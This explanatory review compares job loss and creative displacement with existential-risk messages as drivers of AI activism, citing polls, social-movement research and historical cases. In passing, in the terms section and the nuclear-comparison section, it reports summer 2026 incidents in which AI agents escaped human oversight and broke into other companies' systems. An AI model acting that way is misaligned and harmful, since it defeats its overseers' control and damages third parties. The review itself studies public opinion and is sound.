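# Job loss and threats to creative work as motives for AI activism, compared with existential-risk messages

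## What the dispute is about and what would count as evidence

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) draws on two kinds of concern. The first is that AI systems may take people's jobs, or produce text, pictures and music that compete with the people whose work was used to train them. The second is that systems more capable than humans may escape human control, and that humanity may die out or permanently lose the ability to decide its own future. Each concern has organisations, petitions and draft laws behind it. Campaigners disagree about which one leads more people to support limits on AI and take action, and about whether raising one weakens the other.

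People concerned about job loss can point to a running count of layoffs. US employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about a fifth of all cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026). The count depends on what employers choose to announce. New York began asking employers in 2025 whether AI was a reason for mass layoffs, and no employer cited it on the official notice over the following year. Creative workers also object that companies trained AI on their work without asking. More than 31,000 creators, performers and organisations, including the British Copyright Council, have signed a statement that such unlicensed use is "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works".

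The best-known expression of the concern about human survival is a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the statement's signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the technology.

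Separate camps became visible soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In March 2023 thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Within days, four researchers known for their work on the harms of language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They gave priority to exploited workers and artists "seeing their work stolen for corporate profit", and called the talk of apocalypse a dangerous distraction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say the exchange drew wider attention to tensions between two overlapping communities, "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Activists divided along similar lines. PauseAI formed in 2023 to demand a halt to frontier development, according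 to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, while Hollywood's writers and actors struck that year partly over AI.

Academics in AI safety and AI ethics rarely engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 research papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, likewise found links mostly within each field. Neither study covers campaigners or the public, who may not divide along the same line. The pause letter's signatories asked whether society should "automate away all the jobs" shortly before they asked about losing control of civilisation.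 By April 2026 the British think tank IPPR (2026) was describing one growing anti-AI coalition whose concerns included extreme risks, copyright and children's safety.

### Terms

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. An existential-risk message is a public appeal to act because humans could go extinct or lose control of AI. The 2023 sentence about extinction is purely this kind of message, while the pause letter also includes other reasons to act.

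A near-term harm is one that people can see now or expect soon, such as job loss, the copying of artists' work or harm to children. Creative displacement means that artists, writers and performers lose income, commissions or standing because AI produces substitutes for their work, often after training on it. The copying and the substitution usually happen together, but either can happen without the other. A company may copy a novelist's books without reducing their sales, and a translator may lose every client to a system trained only on licensed text.

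The line between near-term harm and existential risk has moved since 2023. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies wrote to the US Senate that the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into other companies' systems, showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, neither of which was founded to prevent extinction. People can now object to loss of control because of incidents that have already happened, without expecting the end of the world.

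An AI restriction is any rule that limits how AI is built or used, from consent for training data to a halt on the most capable systems. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, which differs from how many say they are worried when a pollster raises it. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, but a person can agree with that and still rank AI below rent, crime and hospital waiting times. Mobilisation is the step from holding a view to acting on it, for example by signing a petition, protesting, striking, donating or voting.

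### From worry to action

Worrying about AI, favouring a restriction on it, saying that one will act, and acting are easy to confuse. A finding about one does not establish the next, because some people drop out at each step, and the rate may depend on what first motivated them.

An invented example makes the point. Suppose that 1,000 people hear a message about job loss and another 1,000 hear one about extinction, with these results:

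| Invented numbers, per 1,000 people | Job-loss message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | 700 | 400 |
| Favour a restriction | 500 | 250 |
| Say they would join a protest | 100 | 60 |
| Join one | 5 | 15 |

In this example, a pollster who stopped at the third row would advise campaigners to talk about jobs, while an organiser who counted the people at the protests would advise them to talk about extinction. Both would have measured correctly, because only one in twenty of the people who promised to protest about jobs turned up, compared with one in four of those who promised to protest about extinction. The last row would not prove that fear of extinction makes better activists. The group behind the extinction message may have telephoned its supporters the night before, while the other group had no telephone list. Turnout could as easily favour the jobs message, since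 the first three rows do not determine the fourth.

Drop-out on this scale is well documented outside AI. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports research by Klandermans and Oegema on the Dutch peace movement of the 1980s. In their sample, 74 per cent opposed the stationing of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but 4 per cent went to a large demonstration against it. People drop out even when the act takes only a minute, such as signing a petition. When Oegema and Klandermans followed people who meant to sign one against the missiles, 18.2 per cent had changed their minds some months later, and 14.8 per cent of the rest never signed, so about 70 of every 100 people who meant to sign did so.

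The survey of residents near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979, is better evidence for a dispute about personal threat because these people lived beside the danger. Of the residents who agreed with the local protest group's aims, 13 per cent took part in its activities. Walsh and Warland asked the others why they had not. About a quarter had never heard of the group, 18 per cent said they were preoccupied with family or personal matters, and only 4 per cent denied that the problem was serious. More alarm would have done little to get most of them involved, though inviting them might have helped.

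Klandermans distinguished consensus mobilisation, which is persuading people to share a movement's aims, from action mobilisation, which is getting them to take part. Below, "mobilisation" alone means action mobilisation. Agreement and participation differ in their causes as well as in their numbers. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Gonzalez Santos and Hoffmann, 2025) compared people in six European countries who had protested, who would consider it, and who would not. Some characteristics became steadily more common from one group to the next. Others distinguished the unwilling from everyone else, but did not distinguish people who had protested from those who would consider it. A message can therefore make more people willing to protest without increasing the number who do.

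The steps do not always come in order. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women activists, most of whom had joined through friends or family. Many said they joined because their convictions had changed, but for most of these women the change came after they had met people already in the movement. Someone may likewise go to an AI protest with a friend and start worrying about AI there.

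### What each concern asks for

People who object to AI as a threat to creative work first demand consent and payment for training data. In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and media organisations, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which the Authors Guild describes as a demand that developers not train AI on unlicensed creative work. The terms that the musicians' union Local 802 AFM published would also let creators refuse training altogether. The campaign wants transparency, licences and payment, and the radio station WSTW reported that it does not want a ban on AI. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports that more than 40 creative-industry organisations in Britain have joined a coalition against unauthorised training.

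Fear for jobs can motivate two kinds of law: limits on replacing workers, and looser rules on how employers may use AI on them. California adopted both kinds in September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored or supported several of these laws. One forbids the California State University to replace its faculty with AI, and another requires that public school employees be people. A third bars employers from using AI to fire workers without human oversight. A fourth requires employers to give notice when AI causes mass layoffs, but still allows the layoffs. FAIR Act NJ, a union-backed campaign for a similar workplace bill in New Jersey, states on its website that the bill "doesn't prohibit AI".

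People who fear for human survival ask for safety testing, a pause, or both. ARI and its co-signatories asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 that would create a regulator able to test such models and block dangerous ones. Under a testing regime, companies may keep building any model that passes.

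A pause, or freeze, is a demand that AI developers stop building more capable systems, for a time or until they meet certain conditions. Advocates have asked for more since 2023, when they called for a six-month pause. A 2025 statement, signed by more than 50,000 people and reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The bill described in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* would ban superintelligence permanently and halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Sanders had earlier pursued the same aim by proposing a moratorium on AI data centres, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data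 Center Moratorium Act* presented as a pause for "the safety of humanity".

Licence fees, safety tests and a pause on new models solve different problems. A licence fee pays an illustrator for past work but doesn't stop clients from using the licensed model for their next commission. A model could pass every test for catastrophic misuse and still replace most of a country's translators. A pause on new models leaves existing ones in use, including those that already do paid work. So an illustrator can demand licensing without having an opinion about superintelligence, and a safety campaigner who insists on testing may not care about copyright. Majority support for "regulating AI" in a poll doesn't show which of these rules the majority wants.

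People with different motives can also support the same demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call to leave work and school in October 2026, gave stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and the chance that AI "could kill us all" as reasons for a freeze. We can't tell from a signature which of these reasons persuaded the person who signed.

### What each kind of study can show

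A survey can estimate how many people worry about AI, how many favour a given rule and, with a suitable question, how salient the issue is to them. It may also show that people who fear for their jobs are more likely to favour restrictions, but the fear may not be the cause, since a general distrust of technology companies could explain both the fear and the support for restrictions.

Survey experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, such as an article on layoffs, an article on extinction, or something unrelated to AI, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the texts if the differences are larger than chance would explain. Most such studies record answers minutes after a single reading,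 so they measure worry, policy support and stated willingness to act. They measure actual behavior only if researchers give participants a way to act, such as a petition to sign or money to donate, and count how many do so.

In a message ranking, people rate several appeals or choose between them. The ranking shows which appeal they find most convincing, but even that appeal may change nobody's mind. Researchers can test whether it changes minds only if some participants see no appeal.

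A case study follows one campaign, strike or protest in detail, and it records people making personal sacrifices, which questionnaires mostly miss. Its weakness is that several causes occur together and are hard to separate. When California's unions won their laws, they had an argument about work, but also members, staff and allies in the legislature. The governor who signed the law on AI firings had vetoed an earlier version the year before, so something other than the basic grievance must have changed, whether the bill's text, the politics or public opinion.

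Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put a degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, believing that AI could cause human extinction within two years. Rehman's story shows that fear of extinction can move a person to act, but a profile of one activist can't show how many others heard the same warning, believed it and did nothing.

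## Why threats to work might move people to act, or fail to

### Economic risk and the demand for protection

Political economists expect the people a machine could replace to demand protection from it. On the risk-insurance account, workers who are more likely to lose their job or part of their wages want the state to insure them against that loss. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, split this account into two steps. Technology has to make workers feel at risk, and that feeling has to change what they want from government. If either step fails, a worker can be highly exposed to AI and still not demand protection.

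Older models of this kind looked only at income: people who earn less than the average want redistribution, and people who earn more don't. Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, added a risk that can fall on the well paid too. They scored each occupation for routine task intensity, R, which is the logarithm of its routine content minus the logarithms of its manual and abstract content. A bookkeeper can score high despite years of training. In simplified form, their model is:

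support for redistribution = constant − a × income + b × R + c × (income × R)

where a, b and c are all positive. One more unit of R therefore raises support by b + c × income. The effect grows with salary because a better-paid worker has more to lose. Using surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, Thewissen and Rueda found that people in routine jobs did want more redistribution. But their index describes the computers of that period, which took over repetitive work. An illustrator would look safe on it.

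AI activists also don't usually ask for redistribution. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) distinguished compensation, which pays people for their losses, from protection, which slows or stops the change that causes them. Most of the Spanish workers they surveyed thought new technology was good for their workplace. The worried minority wanted governments to slow it down, but showed little sign of wanting more compensation than other people did. An experiment that prompted some respondents to think about technology at work had similar results. One likely reason is that an unemployment cheque replaces only workers' wages, while protection also lets them keep their occupation and colleagues.

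If this account is right, people who think their own job is in danger should favour AI restrictions more than people with safe jobs who distrust technology companies just as much, and the gap should be widest among the well paid. But when Gallego and Kurer (2022) reviewed research on earlier technology in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, they found mixed results on whether automation risk changes what workers want from economic policy.

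### Personal and societal concern

Research on voting has long cast doubt on the risk-insurance account's assumption that people think mainly of themselves. Kinder and Kiewiet, in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, found that personal economic grievances had hardly any influence on how Americans voted in congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. Many later survey studies have found that voters respond more to the national economy than to their own finances, although economists who work with election returns are less sure.

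Haslberger and colleagues found something similar with AI. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The people who used it were no more afraid for their jobs afterwards. They were also 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. Yet they supported government training programmes more and placed themselves further to the left politically. The researchers concluded that users expected to benefit personally but worried about everyone else.

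That conclusion is somewhat tentative, because the researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction about job fears and arrived at the societal explanation later. They also inferred the concern for others from the policy answers. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) adds that personal risk may matter more as companies use AI more widely. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that sympathy for displaced workers will produce support for AI restrictions. In this experiment, what may have been sympathy went with support for retraining and less support for limits on the technology.

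Other work suggests societal concern can extend to technology companies. In a survey of 1,035 Australians, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025), in *Policy interventions for the future of work*, found that people who expected technology to replace jobs were more likely to support basic income, training and taxes on technology companies, but not more likely to support limits on working hours. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, expected both motives to raise support for regulating AI, but found clear effects only among people who knew a lot about technology.

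A message about "millions of jobs" should work about as well on a plumber as on a paralegal if societal concern dominates, but mainly on the paralegal if personal concern does. This distinction doesn't separate job-loss messages from existential-risk messages, however, because a person who expects human extinction fears both for themselves and for everyone else.

### When nobody knows who will lose

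Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. That is worrying, but it is a weak basis for a campaign.

Suppose AI will eliminate the jobs of 200 of a company's 1,000 office staff, and each of the 200 will lose $30,000. Campaigning against it costs a participant $8,000 in time and trouble with the boss. If the company published the 200 names, each person on the list would have good reason to join a campaign that could save their job. Without the list, the total loss is still $6 million, but everyone faces a 20 per cent chance of losing $30,000, an expected loss of $6,000, which is less than the cost of joining. Cautious people would pay more than $6,000 to avoid this risk, and people who assume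 others will be laid off would pay less. But uncertainty also raises the number of people with something at stake from 200 to 1,000, and all of them might sign a petition that takes a minute. On this reasoning, uncertainty about who will lose their job produces wide, mild support and few activists.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that when people can't tell in advance who will gain from a reform, voters may reject one that a majority would support once it was in place. Companies can adopt AI without public approval, but restrictions have to get through a legislature, so this bias towards the status quo works against the people who want restrictions. Workers can't tell whose jobs a restriction would save, while the companies that would pay for it know that they would.

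Better forecasts might help workers to organise, but *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely over which occupations are vulnerable, and suggests that this is one reason public opinion remains unsettled. Public beliefs may matter more to politics than the models' forecasts. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that mobilisation will depend on whom the public thinks AI helps and harms. Campaigners could try to shape those beliefs, but *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports that political messages about AI and the economy made people less willing to take part.

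### From grievance to protest

Researchers who study social movements observe that grievances are common but rarely lead to movements. People also need to be angry, know whom to blame, believe that acting could work and, usually, have an organisation that asks them to join. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, gives a similar list and adds trigger events and political openings. The list comes from other movements, such as those for civil rights and the climate, and nobody has yet tested it properly on AI. Applying it leads to different predictions for a laid-off office worker, an illustrator and a person who fears extinction.

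A loss becomes a grievance in this sense only if the person feels wronged. The illustrator has the clearest grievance, because a company copied her pictures without asking and now sells a substitute for them. The office worker has probably lost more money, but employers are allowed to cut jobs, and people often treat redundancy as bad luck or a personal failing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in its focus groups often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The person who fears extinction has not yet lost anything, but objects that a few companies are risking other people's lives without permission.

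Anger matters because fear and shame can keep people from acting. The sociologist William Gamson argued that abstract reasoning about complex future effects doesn't stir the emotions that collective action needs, even in people who accept the reasoning. This is a problem for a campaign built on probabilities of extinction. It may do better by pointing out that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction and kept building AI.

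Office workers may find it hard to blame AI for losing their jobs. Gallego and Kurer found that workers who lost out to earlier technology turned against mainstream parties, often in favour of the populist right, and tended to hold trade and immigration responsible. They suggest that this is because it hurts less to blame foreigners than to admit that a machine can do your job, because politicians offer tariffs and border controls as ready remedies, and because automation arrives too gradually for everyone to notice it at once. AI may be easier to blame, since its products and owners are famous. But a worker has to know that AI was the cause, and official layoff notices, as in New York, may not mention it. The illustrator can name the company that trained on her work. Someone who fears extinction can name the same companies, but many campaigners prefer to blame a race between companies or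 countries, which is a hard target for anger.

People who still have a job are probably more likely to believe that action can work. Screenwriters can stop a production by striking, but an office worker who has already been laid off has no labour to withhold. Gallego and Kurer cite a study of Germany, Britain and Switzerland in which routine workers who held on to threatened jobs were especially likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended to drop out of politics. Fear of job loss may therefore mobilise people better than job loss does. A freelance illustrator can't strike effectively on her own, but she can join a lawsuit or a licensing campaign with a limited, achievable aim. Stopping a global technology looks much harder, so protesting outside an AI company's office is likely to seem worthwhile only to people who think the stakes are high enough to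 justify acting on a tiny chance of success.

Organisation may matter more than any of this. Many inactive sympathisers near Three Mile Island didn't know the local group existed. Actors and screenwriters have unions with strike funds and membership lists. Illustrators have professional associations, but they work alone and are harder to gather. Laid-off office workers may never have had a union, and they have lost daily contact with the colleagues most likely to share their grievance. People who fear extinction have dedicated groups, such as PauseAI, but these groups must recruit strangers one at a time because their members share no workplace or town.

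If the movement researchers are right, creative workers should make up a much larger share of AI campaigners than of the workforce, while laid-off office workers should join far less often than we would expect from the scale of their job losses. Large protests by non-union office workers would be evidence against the theory.

### Three proposed barriers to extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential-risk messages face three psychological obstacles that other messages avoid. They draw all three from general psychology, citing experiments that were not about AI.

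According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and so they play down or reject the message that reminded them. Decades of laboratory studies support the theory, but its standing has fallen. When 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments for the Many Labs 4 project, they found no effect, although defenders of the theory disputed the analysis. Trippenbach and colleagues also supply a counterexample to the idea that people turn away from reminders of death. They report that searches about AI regulation rose in August 2025, after news stories about a teenager who had died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

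Another proposed barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Psychologists have shown this repeatedly since the 1970s, including in highly educated people. This bias could make a rapid take-off, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, sound like fantasy. However, someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how soon it will do their job. The bias is therefore a reason to expect complacency about AI in general, but it doesn't favor either message.

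The remaining barrier is the lack of personal reference. Experiments have firmly established that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But these experiments test memory for things like word lists, and it is a guess that the effect extends to joining a march. The argument also doesn't clearly favour jobs, because Trippenbach and colleagues, in discussing the suicide stories, list job disruption with extinction among subjects that may seem remote from daily life.

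Their other evidence is that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement, although polls showed that about 60 per cent of people were concerned about loss of control. That is a fair description of 2025, but fear for jobs had not produced a mass movement against AI by then either, so both messages would fail the same test.

Another idea, psychological distance, is that events tend to feel abstract and less urgent when they seem unlikely or far away in time or place. If so, a layoff next month should move people more than a catastrophe at some unknown date. The only direct test on AI gives little support for this. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which a forecast of job-threatening AI by 2060 raised worry, while forecasts for 2026 and 2030 did not. Which threat feels closer also depends on the person.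 Some PauseAI volunteers expect extinction within a few years, while a young accountant may expect automation in middle age. A fair test would therefore vary the date and the danger separately.

### Nuclear weapons, machine-breakers and modified crops

Nuclear weapons also threatened to kill everyone, yet people marched against them in enormous numbers, including about a million in New York in June 1982. Trippenbach and colleagues address this objection to these barriers by discussing *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract to the film's audience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War.

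The reply is reasonable, but if people will march against their own annihilation once they can picture it, then the tendency to avoid thoughts of death is not much of a barrier, and the argument rests on personal reference alone. Memory of the war can't fully explain the marches either, because a student who marched at 20 in 1982 was born 17 years after it ended. The peace movement had other advantages. In the Netherlands, churches helped to organise it, and protesters could oppose a government decision about particular missiles and vote that government out. Campaigners against AI could in principle gain similar advantages. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about personal reference, the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 should have made existential-risk messages more persuasive than they were in 2025.

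The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, are the standard example of revolt against automation. They were skilled workers with a good living to lose, which fits the risk-insurance account fairly well, and they demanded protection more than compensation. They also knew who would lose and which mill owner to blame, and they lived among people of the same trade. They resemble today's illustrators and screenwriters in these ways more than they resemble office workers scattered across many firms. Their protests ended in military repression, but Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, traces the later trade unions and the Labour Party back to them. Gallego and Kurer note that movements aimed directly at machines have been rare. Displaced workers have more often directed their discontent at other targets.

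The economic theories have more trouble explaining Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. Few of the protesters stood to lose a job, and nobody could identify a person the crops had harmed. Opposition still rose sharply after mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, shook trust in food regulators. Environmental groups, consumer organisations and farmers worked together and blamed the seed company Monsanto. Supermarkets withdrew modified ingredients, and European governments blocked new approvals for several years. Fear of future harm was enough to move people to act when they had organisations and someone to blame. Ordinary people could also take part easily by leaving a product on the shelf, a choice that an office worker doesn't have when an employer buys an AI system.

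## Opinion surveys on jobs, creative work and human survival

### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share has grown. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 about AI's effect on US jobs over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in August 2024, and 5 per cent expected more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 per cent expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier.

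Other questions produce lower figures. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports 63 per cent for an Economist/YouGov question about the number of jobs available. Balara (2026) describes a Fox News poll of voters in April, in which 56 per cent said AI hurts job creation and 21 per cent said it helps. Fox asked about the present, which probably explains part of the gap, since people can think AI has done little damage so far and still expect a lot by 2046.

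British opinion is similar. The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults between 16 and 29 April for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Fifty-seven per cent thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and lead to widespread unemployment, and 22 per cent thought this would happen fast enough to cause civil unrest. Fifty-six per cent agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25 per cent agreed with the World Economic Forum that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced, so survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown doesn't explain the pessimism.

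Far fewer people fear for their own job than expect AI to cut jobs overall. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. According to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), only 30 per cent feared that it would make their own job obsolete. King's College London found a similar gap among British workers, of whom 69 per cent worried about the economic impact of AI job losses and 38 per cent worried that AI would replace them. Americans are also more likely to see AI as a risk to society than to themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 48.6 per cent called AI very or extremely risky for society and 24.1 per cent called it that risky for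 themselves.

People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but not to take their own may be right on both counts. If AI eliminated one job in five, the 70 per cent who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the people who expected to keep theirs. A campaign that appeals to workers' concern for their own jobs could reach about a third of them at most, while one that appeals to concern about society could reach about twice as many. But in Quinnipiac's polling, the share concerned about their own jobs rose by nearly half in a year, from 21 per cent in 2025.

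### Creative work

National pollsters pay much less attention to AI displacing creative work. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. Labow discusses five possible US government priorities for AI, including protecting workers, but none concerns artists, copyright or consent for training.

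The nearest recent evidence is about people's own creativity. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) draws on earlier Pew surveys in which adults under 30 largely expected AI to make creativity scarcer. These young adults were as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as to say that they help it. These answers don't show what people think about artists' incomes, since someone who feels that a chatbot is dulling their imagination may still be happy to buy a birthday card designed by an AI system.

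A useful poll would have to ask separately whether people want AI-made art, whether companies should need an artist's consent to train on their work, and whether companies should pay the artist for it. The answers could easily differ, because a person who enjoys AI-made pictures may also think that illustrators should be paid. Many respondents don't know how companies train AI models, so the pollster has to explain it first. Saying that companies "copied artists' work without permission" would probably produce more support for payment than saying that a model "learned from pictures on the public internet".

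Figures on job loss can't fill this gap, because people can object to the copying without expecting many illustrators to lose work.

### Human survival

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported the highest recent figure. It found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome.

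The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent said that human extinction because of AI was likely. People are less likely to think of AI as a cause of extinction when nobody suggests it. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey in which 300 Americans were asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and about a third included AI.

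| Source and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likelihood that AI will cause human extinction | 27% say it is likely |
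| Existential Risk Observatory, 2026 | Three possible causes of extinction, in people's own words | 34% include AI |

Timing may explain some of the difference between 73 and 27 per cent, because The Argument's survey came before the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents. But the wording alone could explain most of it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. So Quinnipiac's figure does not measure the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

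The wording also affects how survival compares with jobs. Pollsters usually ask what people expect to happen to jobs, but they ask how concerned people are about survival. Far more people expect job losses than extinction, with 71 per cent expecting fewer jobs and 27 per cent thinking extinction likely. Levels of concern are about the same. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and Quinnipiac found 73 per cent concerned about survival, although the Reuters/Ipsos poll is older. Job-loss campaigners can therefore choose polls that make survival look like a much weaker cause, while survival campaigners can choose polls that show the two about level.

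### Pace and regulation

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63 per cent in February. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and Labow reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The two polls differ in wording and in how they treat unsure respondents, but they give no sign that the summer's incidents changed many people's minds about speed.

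People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 55 per cent said slowing down would be good, 13 per cent said it would be bad, and nearly a third gave neither answer. The 77 per cent who chose stopping or slowing down in Quinnipiac's poll probably include many people like this last group, who have no firm view but lean towards caution when they have to pick an option.

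Support for AI regulation in general is broad. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12 per cent wanted less. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 US citizens between February and March, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Britain, 66 per cent of respondents to a King's College London poll said the government should regulate AI companies closely even if this slowed development.

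Most people still favour regulation when pollsters mention a downside, as they did in the British question. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation was preferred by 59 per cent and minimal regulation by 25 per cent, which suggests that about a quarter of Americans would listen to an argument about lost innovation.

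Support may be weaker for rules that would directly protect jobs. The Argument found that in most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where its staff say AI has already had the most effect. In Britain, 53 per cent supported guaranteed retraining for workers displaced by AI, and the same share supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Most people expect AI to destroy jobs, but many of them would rather help displaced workers than forbid companies to replace them.

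### How the form of the question changes the ranking

GovAI's review of AI polling, *What does the public think about AI*, found that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. Framing matters especially when a pollster wants to know which concern is greatest.

When people rate concerns one at a time, they can rate all of them highly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said that protecting US workers should be a high priority for the government, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Both aims are popular, but the poll doesn't show which one a campaigner should lead with. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports on a study in which people rated 16 concerns separately. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and the others, including jobs and extinction, clustered closely together.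 Comparing only jobs and extinction therefore leaves out much of what worries people about AI.

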